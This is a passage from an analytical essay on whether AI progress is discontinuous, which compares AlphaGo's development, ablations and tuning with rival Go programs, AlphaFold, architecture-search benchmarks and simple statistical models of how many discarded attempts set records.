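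*Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) confirms that darkfmcts3 was winning when it ran out of time against Zen. But darkfmcts3 also lost on time to DolBaram, in a position the organiser thought was already lost. If darkfmcts3 had beaten Zen and no other result had changed, it would have tied with DolBaram on six wins, and DolBaram would have taken first place on the second tie-break. The claim about first place is therefore doubtful, though darkfmcts3 was clearly competitive with the best public programs.

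Two other entrants, Aya and HiraBot, also used neural networks. They finished fifth and sixth, so a network was not enough to put a program ahead.

### How far behind Zen was

The strongest known rival was Zen19X, the experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage writes that it had reportedly improved by using neural networks, but the evidence is mixed. In the forum thread *Deep Zen Go*, pookpooi (2016) shares a translation of a press conference that Zen's backers held around the end of February. According to the translation, Zen's developer had asked the Japanese company Dwango for help because he lacked the resources to develop deep learning himself. He may have used a small network by then, but it was probably not comparable to AlphaGo's.

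If a KGS grade is worth 230 points, a 7-dan program would have rated about 2,160 on DeepMind's scale. This would reduce the lead of the AlphaGo version that played Fan Hui from 1,211 to about 980 points, or from 5.3 stones to 4.3. Zen's team thought the gap was only about 500 points. They expected to gain 400 points from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes, and aimed to beat AlphaGo within six months to a year. They were announcing a new project, so they had good reason to sound optimistic. In February, Zen beat the professional 8-dan Atsushi Ida with a four-stone handicap, but one forum member who looked through the game found it unimpressive and thought the handicap was too large (*Computers reach 6d on KGS*).

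These figures compare Zen in January with AlphaGo in October. AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches. If it improved at a steady rate, it was 360 points stronger by January, and its lead over Zen was about 1,340 points. Zen19X therefore narrows the gap to the published version of AlphaGo, but DeepMind's actual lead was probably growing.

Outsiders could not have known about AlphaGo's lead. In the tournament on 10 January, Zen and DolBaram had six wins each, and Zen placed first only on the tie-break. Anyone who used these results to measure the gap between the two best Go programs would have found almost no gap, even though AlphaGo had beaten a professional three months earlier. Comparing the winner with the runner-up is unreliable when the list of competitors is incomplete, because a missing competitor may be the leader.

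### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues tested versions of AlphaGo with individual components removed. All versions ran on a single machine with the same hardware and had about five seconds per move. The last column shows how often AlphaGo won after giving Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap.

| Version | Elo rating | Wins against Crazy Stone | Wins with the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
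| Complete | 2,890 | 100% | 77% |
| No value network | 2,416 | 98% | 53% |
| No rollouts | 2,177 | 74% | 12% |
| No policy network | 2,077 | 80% | 15% |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 | 5% | 0% |

Every version of AlphaGo with two of the three components was stronger than Crazy Stone, which rated 1,929. The version with only rollouts was much weaker, partly because DeepMind's rollouts used less hand-written Go knowledge than its rivals' did. The version without rollouts still searched. With no search at all, the policy network rated 1,517 and won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, so Brundage is mistaken in writing that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without Monte Carlo tree search.

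The value network helped less against other programs than the ratings suggest. Removing it lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, largely because the full version won 95% of its games against the version without it. But in handicap games against Crazy Stone, removing it lowered AlphaGo's win rate only from 77% to 53%, a loss of about 190 points. The drop against Zen, from 86% to 67%, is almost the same in points. The value network was therefore worth about one stone against other programs and two against other versions of AlphaGo.

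### Did a small technical advance break the trend?

These results help to test Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo added little to earlier techniques but broke the trend in Go. In a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he uses AlphaGo as one example against the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology must have only slightly less impact. He argues that an earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 ideas that a later one needs without being 95% as capable.

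Another example is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, a reactor had almost done so. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, while a factor of 1.001 makes it grow. After 10,000 generations, the lower factor leaves about 0.00005 times the starting number of neutrons, and the higher factor about 22,000 times. In a process like this, it is hard to predict from a near-miss what a success will look like.

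The value network is the best candidate for AlphaGo's new idea. Monte Carlo tree search was already standard, and several groups had published networks that predicted moves. In *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (computer Go using deep learning), Ito and Muramatsu (2016) consider those networks an early warning, but say that a network able to judge positions surprised computer-Go researchers. Earlier neural networks for judging positions had reached only a weak kyu level, and only on small boards. According to pookpooi's summary of a translated interview, Tian also said that darkforest lacked a value network.

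AlphaGo without its value network is therefore roughly what DeepMind could build from ideas that others already had. It was 487 points stronger than Crazy Stone, about half of the complete version's 961-point lead. Measured by the handicap games, those existing ideas accounted for most of the lead. This supports Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo needed few new ideas, and his suggestion that DeepMind was unusually good at combining existing ones.

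But the ratings show no sign of a threshold like a reactor's. Each network was useful without the other. Adding the policy network to a program with only rollouts raised its rating by 959 points, and adding the value network instead raised it by 620. Adding both raised it by 1,433, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. The reduced versions also fill in the range between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo, with no gap larger than 474 points.

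Yudkowsky could reply that nobody had released those intermediate programs, so the public saw one large step. But AlphaGo departed only slightly from the long-term trend, so the claim that it broke the trend is weaker than the claim that it needed few new ideas.

### Why a reduced AlphaGo is not the second-best design

The rating of 2,416 may understate how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was, which is what Rice asked, because DeepMind designed the rest of AlphaGo to work with a value network. Silver and colleagues explain that they used fairly simple rollouts and relied on the value network to judge positions more accurately. A team without a value network would probably have spent more effort on its rollouts, and could have ended up with a better program than AlphaGo with its value network removed.

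Testing the winner with a component removed can also overstate how strong the second-best attempt would have been. Without the value network, AlphaGo still had a policy network, search and rollouts, the same general approach as darkfmcts3. Yet this reduced version won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, while darkfmcts3 ranked a grade below Crazy Stone on KGS. The reduced version benefited from everything DeepMind had learned while building the complete one. An independent team, or DeepMind itself at an earlier stage, might have made a much weaker program from the same components.

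Silver and colleagues also report some designs that performed very similarly to the one they used. AlphaGo's policy network had 192 filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer. Versions of AlphaGo whose policy networks had 128 and 256 filters won 53% and 55% of their games against the match version. In this narrow sense, the second-best attempt was practically as good as the winner. But changing the number of filters is a minor adjustment, and Rice was asking about different architectures. An ablation cannot reveal those, because it only removes components the developer kept.

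### How copying shortens the catch-up time

Zen improved quickly after DeepMind published its methods. *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016), an announcement by the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, says that Zen reached 9 dan on KGS in September 2016. That was three grades above its level from 2012 to 2015. By then it was generally considered the second-best program because, like AlphaGo, it used deep learning. By March 2017 it also had a value network, according to one of its programmers (Kato 2017, *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*).

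In the summer of 2016, Zen had mixed results against 9-dan professionals who gave it two stones, which puts it at about 7½ dan on Wedd's scale. AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui had put AlphaGo at about 7⅔ dan. By this measure, Zen took less than a year to come close to the AlphaGo of October 2015. Converting KGS ranks to DeepMind's ratings suggests that it took longer, since Zen's rank of 9 dan converts to only about 2,620 points. But 9 dan is the highest rank on KGS, so Zen may have been stronger than that.

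Zen caught up much faster than the old trend would suggest. At one stone a year, AlphaGo's lead of 4.3 stones should have lasted more than four years. But Zen's team could read how DeepMind had built AlphaGo, and it had new support from Dwango and researchers at Tokyo University. The short delay therefore doesn't mean that AlphaGo was only a year ahead of what others would have achieved on their own. Catch-up time depends on how easily rivals can copy an advance as well as how far ahead it was. Zen had also caught up only with an old version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind had since improved.

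The original gap reflects DeepMind's advantage in people, experience and hardware as well as the quality of its ideas. Tian pointed out that Facebook had started from nothing in 2015. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, gives two possible reasons why others could not simply build AlphaGo Zero: Google's special chips and DeepMind's unusual skill at using existing ideas. Comparing DeepMind with a rival that had the same chips would have helped to separate these two explanations.

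### AlphaFold and the next-best group

Protein-structure prediction allows a cleaner comparison. In the CASP contest, held every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors score all the entries in the same way. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first at CASP13 in 2018. According to DeepMind's paper, AlphaFold made accurate predictions for 24 of the 43 hardest protein sections, compared with 14 for the next-best method.

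At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of a protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next-best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. Yudkowsky uses this result against the expectation that some other group would have had a system 90% as good before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2. He is right about the groups that entered, but the gap alone does not show how far AlphaFold 2 was from the earlier trend in accuracy.

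As in Go, the lead shrank quickly once others knew roughly what DeepMind had done. By July 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington had published RoseTTAFold, which used related ideas and approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. So even a large gap in a contest can mostly close in under a year.

### Leads in frontier AI

The most advanced general AI models have much closer rivals. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the median time in the lead was about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months.

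Both figures depend on how fast the field is moving. Epoch estimated that progress after April 2024 was 15.5 points a year, so a four-month lag is a gap of about five points. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, the same gap would have been a lag of more than seven months. Followers can therefore halve their delay when progress speeds up, even if they come no closer in ability. A short tenure also doesn't show how much better the next leader was.

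Competition can be close even when progress is very fast, as in the invented case where the winner scored 150 and its rival 148. Close competition makes a large lead by one developer less likely, but these figures only cover models that outsiders can test. A company's best model may be unreleased, as AlphaGo was in the last months of 2015, so the true lag behind it could be longer than four months.

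## Counting the attempts that were abandoned

Rice conjectures on Issawiki that many discarded designs would mean smoother progress inside DeepMind. This is true only under certain conditions, and we can't tell from the number of attempts alone whether those conditions hold.

### Secrecy and technique

Suppose the best public Go program has a rating of 1,900, and a company builds six versions of a new one, with ratings of 2,000, 2,100, 2,300, 2,450, 2,700 and 2,900. No version is more than 250 points better than the one before it. If the company releases only the last version, outsiders see the record go from 1,900 to 2,900 in one step.

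If earlier programs had improved by 200 points a year and each version took three months to build, the largest internal step equals 1.25 years of progress at that rate, or a jump of one year after subtracting the three months. The public record stands still for 18 months and then rises by five years of progress, a jump of 3.5 years. Most of the public jump therefore comes from secrecy. The company still progressed more than three times as fast as the old trend, so outsiders would have seen mainly a change in slope if it had released every version.

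If the six versions had instead been rated 1,300, 1,500, 1,600, 1,750, 1,850 and 2,900, the number of attempts and the result outsiders see would be the same, but the company would also have seen a jump, of 1,050 points, at the last step. The order of the attempts also matters. If the company had reached 2,900 on its second attempt and then tried weaker designs because they were cheaper to run, those designs would fill the gap on a graph without making the progress any less sudden.

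Rice asks whether a jump inside DeepMind would be evidence for discontinuities in general. It would be better evidence than a public jump, which can come entirely from a company's decision about what to release.

### How many attempts set a record

The simplest model treats the attempts as N independent draws from the same distribution, as if the developer learned nothing from one design to the next. The kth attempt is the best so far with probability 1/k, because each of the first k attempts is equally likely to be the best of them. The expected number of records is therefore

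1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

This gives 2.9 records for ten attempts, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand, whatever the distribution, as long as there are no ties.

A developer who discarded 99 designs before stopping would typically have set only about five internal records, including the first attempt, which is a record automatically. Every other design was weaker than one the developer had already built. Some of the early records may also be below the best public program, which leaves even fewer steps within the gap that outsiders see.

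### How far the best attempt is ahead

Rice particularly wanted to know how good the second-best attempt was. If the last attempt is the best, the second-best is the previous internal record, so the gap between them is the size of the final step. The expected gap depends on how quickly very strong designs become rare.

| Distribution of strength | Expected gap, 10 attempts | Expected gap, 100 attempts |
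|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

The rows use different scales, so only the change from left to right is meaningful.

With a uniform distribution, N attempts divide the range into N + 1 pieces of equal average length. One of these pieces is the gap between the best attempt and the second-best, so the expected gap is 1/(N + 1) of the range. As Rice expected, attempts below a fixed ceiling sit closer together as their number grows. With a normal distribution the gap also shrinks, but slowly. If the standard deviation between designs is 300 Elo points, going from ten attempts to a hundred reduces the expected gap from about 160 points to 110.

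In an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that a design is stronger than x is e^(−x/m). Suppose the second-best attempt has strength s. The best attempt is then a draw from the same distribution, and all we know about it is that it is above s. The chance that it beats s by more than x is

P(X > s + x | X > s) = e^(−(s + x)/m) / e^(−s/m) = e^(−x/m)

The s cancels out, so the expected gap is m however strong the second-best attempt is. Extra attempts raise the best and the second-best by the same amount on average, so the number of discarded designs doesn't help predict the gap.

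A power law has a heavier tail. If the chance of an attempt exceeding x is x^(−a), the same calculation puts the chance of a gap larger than x at (1 + x/s)^(−a), which still depends on s, the strength of the second-best attempt. The expected gap is s/(a − 1), so it grows in proportion to s. When a is 2, ten times as many attempts make the gap about three times as large. Under a power law, learning that DeepMind had discarded many designs should make us expect a bigger final step, which is the opposite of Rice's conjecture.

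Which case applies can depend on the unit. If the strength of designs has an exponential tail in Elo, it has a power-law tail in Felten's ExpElo, because ExpElo is the exponential of Elo. For the same attempts, the gap would then stay constant in Elo and grow in ExpElo.

Even with a thin tail, the spread between designs usually matters more than their number. Single-machine AlphaGo was 961 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. If the tail is exponential with a mean of 100 points, the chance that DeepMind's best design beat its second-best by that much is about one in 15,000. With a mean of 300 points, it is 4%. These chances are the same whether DeepMind made ten attempts or a thousand, so the ratings of a few typical discarded designs would be more useful than a complete count.

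### Economic models of search

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses the same mathematics to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply. In its model, researchers draw new production techniques from probability distributions, and a technique is a breakthrough if it beats the best one known. Breakthroughs become harder to find as the best technique improves. In the formula above, each doubling of the total number of attempts adds only about 0.7 records, so researchers have to keep doubling that total to set records at a steady rate.

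Productivity grows at a steady percentage rate in this model only if the distribution of techniques has a power-law tail. The logarithm of productivity then has an exponential tail, so each breakthrough improves on the last by the same average percentage, no matter how many attempts have failed. The long-run trend is a smooth exponential even though the steps don't get smaller.

However, the steps can get smaller when measured in years. If the total number of attempts grows by 10% a year, records arrive about ten years apart, and each is worth about ten years of progress on average. If the total grows by 50% a year, both figures fall to about two and a half years. For distributions of this kind, progress looks smooth to a forecaster because the number of attempts is growing fast, not because many past attempts have failed.

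The economist Charles Jones has studied a version in which new ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients. With k ingredients there are 2^k combinations, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes to try. The expected best of N draws from an exponential distribution with mean m is about m(ln N + 0.58), so if researchers could test every recipe, one more ingredient would raise the best result by about 0.7m. AlphaGo's value network was a new ingredient that DeepMind could combine with existing networks and search methods. In this model, a new ingredient adds a huge number of possible designs but improves the best one only modestly, unless the tail is heavier than exponential.

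### Attempts that build on one another

Developers rarely start each attempt from scratch. Suppose instead that every attempt modifies the best version so far, and that its effect is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 Elo points. The developer keeps only the improvements. Half the modifications raise the rating, by 40 points on average, so a hundred attempts produce about 50 improvements and a total gain of about 2,000 points. The best of a hundred independent designs with the same spread would be only about 125 points above the average design.

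In practice the easy improvements run out, so the total would be lower. But Rice's expectation holds much better here, because the number of records grows in proportion to the number of attempts rather than to its logarithm. For a given total gain, more successful modifications mean smaller steps.

The intermediate points in this series are versions that the developer kept for a while and then replaced, not designs rejected at once. Rice's phrase "thrown away" could refer to either. Fifty replaced versions would be good evidence of gradual progress, but fifty immediate failures might only mean that the problem was hard.

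### What happens when researchers test every design

Developers seldom publish the results of everything they tried, but some researchers have done so for small image-recognition networks. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained all of the about 423,000 designs in a limited family of networks to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. Each network repeated a small building block, and the designs differed only in how the parts of this block were connected and which of three operations each part performed. The researchers trained every design three times at each of four training lengths, which took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's specialised chips.

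More than half of the designs classified over 90% of the test pictures correctly. The best averaged 94.32%, but 11 others were within two standard errors of it, so there was no clear winner. Designs based on ResNet and Inception, two well-known hand-designed networks, scored 93.12% and 92.95%. The best design therefore made about 17% fewer errors than the ResNet-like one. This is close to the case of a fixed ceiling, in which a large number of attempts does imply a small gap at the top.

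A smaller sample from a different family gave a similar result. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) reports the accuracy of 214 randomly chosen designs, which averaged 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 214 should score about 97.67% and lead the second-best by less than 0.1 points. The actual best scored 97.56%. The worst scored 96.18%, further below the average than expected, so the designs had a longer tail of bad results than of good ones.

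The number of building blocks, which researchers choose by hand before the search begins, had a much larger effect on accuracy than the differences between designs. A developer could test hundreds of variations, find that they all perform alike, and still gain a lot by changing something they all share.

*NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compared 25 benchmarks for this kind of search and found that other families have different distributions. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) used normal distributions, cut off at 0 and 1, to model results on three sets of images. The model predicted fairly accurately how well a search would do if it improved a design through small changes. These results support thin tails for variations within a family, but there is no reason to assume the same shape for a set of very different Go programs.

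The 423,000 designs also support the idea that attempts build on one another. Ying and colleagues counted swapping an operation, or adding or removing a connection, as one change. Designs that differed by a few changes had similar accuracy, but the similarity disappeared beyond about six changes, so a bigger redesign is more like a fresh draw. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies good designs, began to beat random search after about 25 designs. It reached random search's final performance about five times faster and then kept improving.

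Every network in this collection was built only from components the researchers had allowed. The collection is therefore good evidence about refinements, but it can't be used to test whether a new component, such as the value network DeepMind added to the design of earlier Go programs, causes a jump.

### What DeepMind published about its attempts

According to Zemel's *COMS 4995 Lecture 16*, the project began in the summer of 2014 as an internship for Chris Maddison, a graduate student at the University of Toronto. That December, about ten months before the match with Fan Hui, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described five networks that chose moves without search. The last column converts the networks' results against GnuGo into Elo.

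| Layers | Filters per layer | Wins against GnuGo | Elo relative to GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 3.4% | −580 |
| 3 | 128 | 61.8% | +80 |
| 6 | 128 | 84.4% | +290 |
| 10 | 128 | 94.7% | +500 |
| 12 | 128 | 97.2% | +620 |

Maddison and colleagues write that greater depth and size led to "a qualitative jump in performance". Measured in Elo, the gains from adding layers look fairly gradual, with no step larger than about 210 points. The largest step, roughly 660 points, came from using eight times as many filters. Networks with 32 or 64 filters would probably have filled much of that gap. These results come from a planned comparison, so they do not show the order in which the team built the networks.

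A rejected design may be a poor guide to the strength of the final one. For example, in the same paper, Maddison and colleagues forced some networks to treat rotated and reflected boards identically. This raised move-prediction accuracy from 43.3% to 44.3% in a three-layer network, but made no real difference with six layers (49.6% without it and 49.4% with it).

The team also combined the 12-layer network with tree search. At 100,000 rollouts per move, this early program won 87% of its games against the network alone, a lead of about 330 points. That lead, together with the network's results against GnuGo and Pachi and DeepMind's later ratings of those two programs, puts the early program's rating at roughly 1,250 to 1,400. The estimate is rough because the programs played under different conditions, but the early program was clearly much weaker than Crazy Stone, which was rated 1,929.

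By October 2015, single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,890. DeepMind's program had gained about 1,500 points or more in ten months and overtaken every public program. Some of this gain came from hardware, since the early program used one GPU and AlphaGo used eight. With one GPU, AlphaGo was rated around 2,200, which reduces the gain to between 800 and 950 points. That is still at least four years of progress at Christiano's estimate of 200 points a year.

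DeepMind's papers give no ratings for complete programs that the team built between these two dates. They mention one rejected version from this period, the weaker one that searched with the policy network improved by reinforcement learning. It may have been almost as good as the version that played Fan Hui, or several hundred points worse.

### Tuning before and after the Lee Sedol match

More is known about how DeepMind refined finished versions. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaGo's development involved "many design iterations". After completing a version, the team tuned settings such as how widely the search explored and how much weight it gave to the value network. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting to test based on the results so far.

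In two iterations before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% in one and 64.4% in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. The team carried the new settings into the next version, so the gains accumulated. Tuning how AlphaGo divided its thinking time between moves gave it a 66.5% win rate against a version that spent 30 seconds on each move, a gain of about 120 Elo points.

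The three gains add up to a little over 300 points, compared with about 600 between the versions that played Fan Hui and Lee. Tuning may therefore account for up to half of that improvement. But Chen and colleagues do not date the two iterations, one of which may have come before the Fan Hui match. Games between versions of the same program also tend to exaggerate gains.

The team also tuned very fast versions of AlphaGo, which took about a quarter of a second per move and generated games for training. Four of these gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 points. Tuning could therefore add more points than a year of progress at the old rate, even without a change in design.

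During development, tuning gradually shifted weight from the rollouts to the value network, until DeepMind abandoned rollouts altogether. A program with rollouts and one without look like two separate attempts on a list of designs, although DeepMind moved from one to the other by adjusting this weighting.

This tuning also shows how hard it is to define an attempt. Chen and colleagues expected to find a good setting within a few hundred trials, usually of 50 games each. If each trial counts as an attempt, AlphaGo took hundreds or thousands, but if only new architectures count, it may have taken very few. Luck also affects the results of such short trials. Among 200 equally strong settings, the luckiest would be expected to win about 69% of its 50 games and appear 140 points better than it was. The team therefore chose settings using a statistical model of all the results instead of picking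 the highest score.

### Four networks for AlphaGo Zero

The largest known steps came from changes to the networks. Silver and colleagues compared the architecture of the AlphaGo that beat Lee with that of AlphaGo Zero, which had two important changes. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, and it combined the policy and value networks into one. The researchers built networks with both changes, either one, or neither, then trained all four on the same games and added the same search to each.

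Switching to a residual network improved performance by over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. At 200 points a year, each change equaled about three years of progress. If DeepMind adopted them one at a time, the intermediate program would have split the jump into two steps, but each would still have been large.

DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. Master had both changes, so they could account for all of its 1,119-point gain over the version that beat Lee. However, DeepMind also changed the training and search methods in that period. The four-way comparison used games generated by the finished AlphaGo Zero, so it can't be used to tell which change DeepMind made first or how well that change worked at the time.

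AlphaGo Zero's training gives a much more detailed internal series. The program saved a new version of its network after every 1,000 training steps, or about 700 versions in the three-day run. Each version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them, a lead of about 35 Elo points. Silver and colleagues report that progress was smooth, but the program went from random moves to superhuman play in 36 hours, by which time it had overtaken the version that beat Lee. Even gradual improvement gives forecasters little warning if it all happens within a few days.

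These 700 networks were stages in training one design. Silver and colleagues mention only three training runs for AlphaGo Zero, which were a preliminary run, the three-day run and a 40-day run with a larger network. The number of attempts could therefore be one if we count designs, three if we count runs, or several hundred if we count networks.

The published evidence suggests that progress inside DeepMind was smoother than it appears in the public record but still uneven. Tuning added around 100 points, and some new components added several hundred. For the period before October 2015, which matters most for Rice's question, outsiders still don't know how many architectures the team tried, how strong they were, or when one first overtook Crazy Stone. They also don't know whether the value network helped as soon as DeepMind added it or only after months of work.

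### How much computing power goes into experiments

AI companies now spend far more on experiments than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which around $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The estimate relies on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch's own guesses about the cost of each model.

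Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the comparison to two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Three companies are too few to show whether those behind the leaders need fewer experiments, as one might expect if they can learn from what others have already tried. MiniMax's share is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's is not.

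These figures confirm that most of the work is hidden, but they can't be used to count abandoned attempts. The remaining money also pays for synthetic training data and basic research. Even if OpenAI had spent its whole remainder on testing designs, that could have paid for either about nine failures as expensive as its final runs or more than 900 tests at a hundredth of the cost.

Whether a company can foresee a jump in performance also depends on the kind of experiments it ran. Companies test ideas at several scales before they commit to a final run. If performance improves steadily from the small tests to the large ones, the company can see a strong model coming long before outsiders can. If the company spent the money on large runs that failed for unrelated reasons, the final success could surprise it as well. Outsiders would need the sizes, dates and scores of the experiments to distinguish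 these cases, and the spending totals do not include them.
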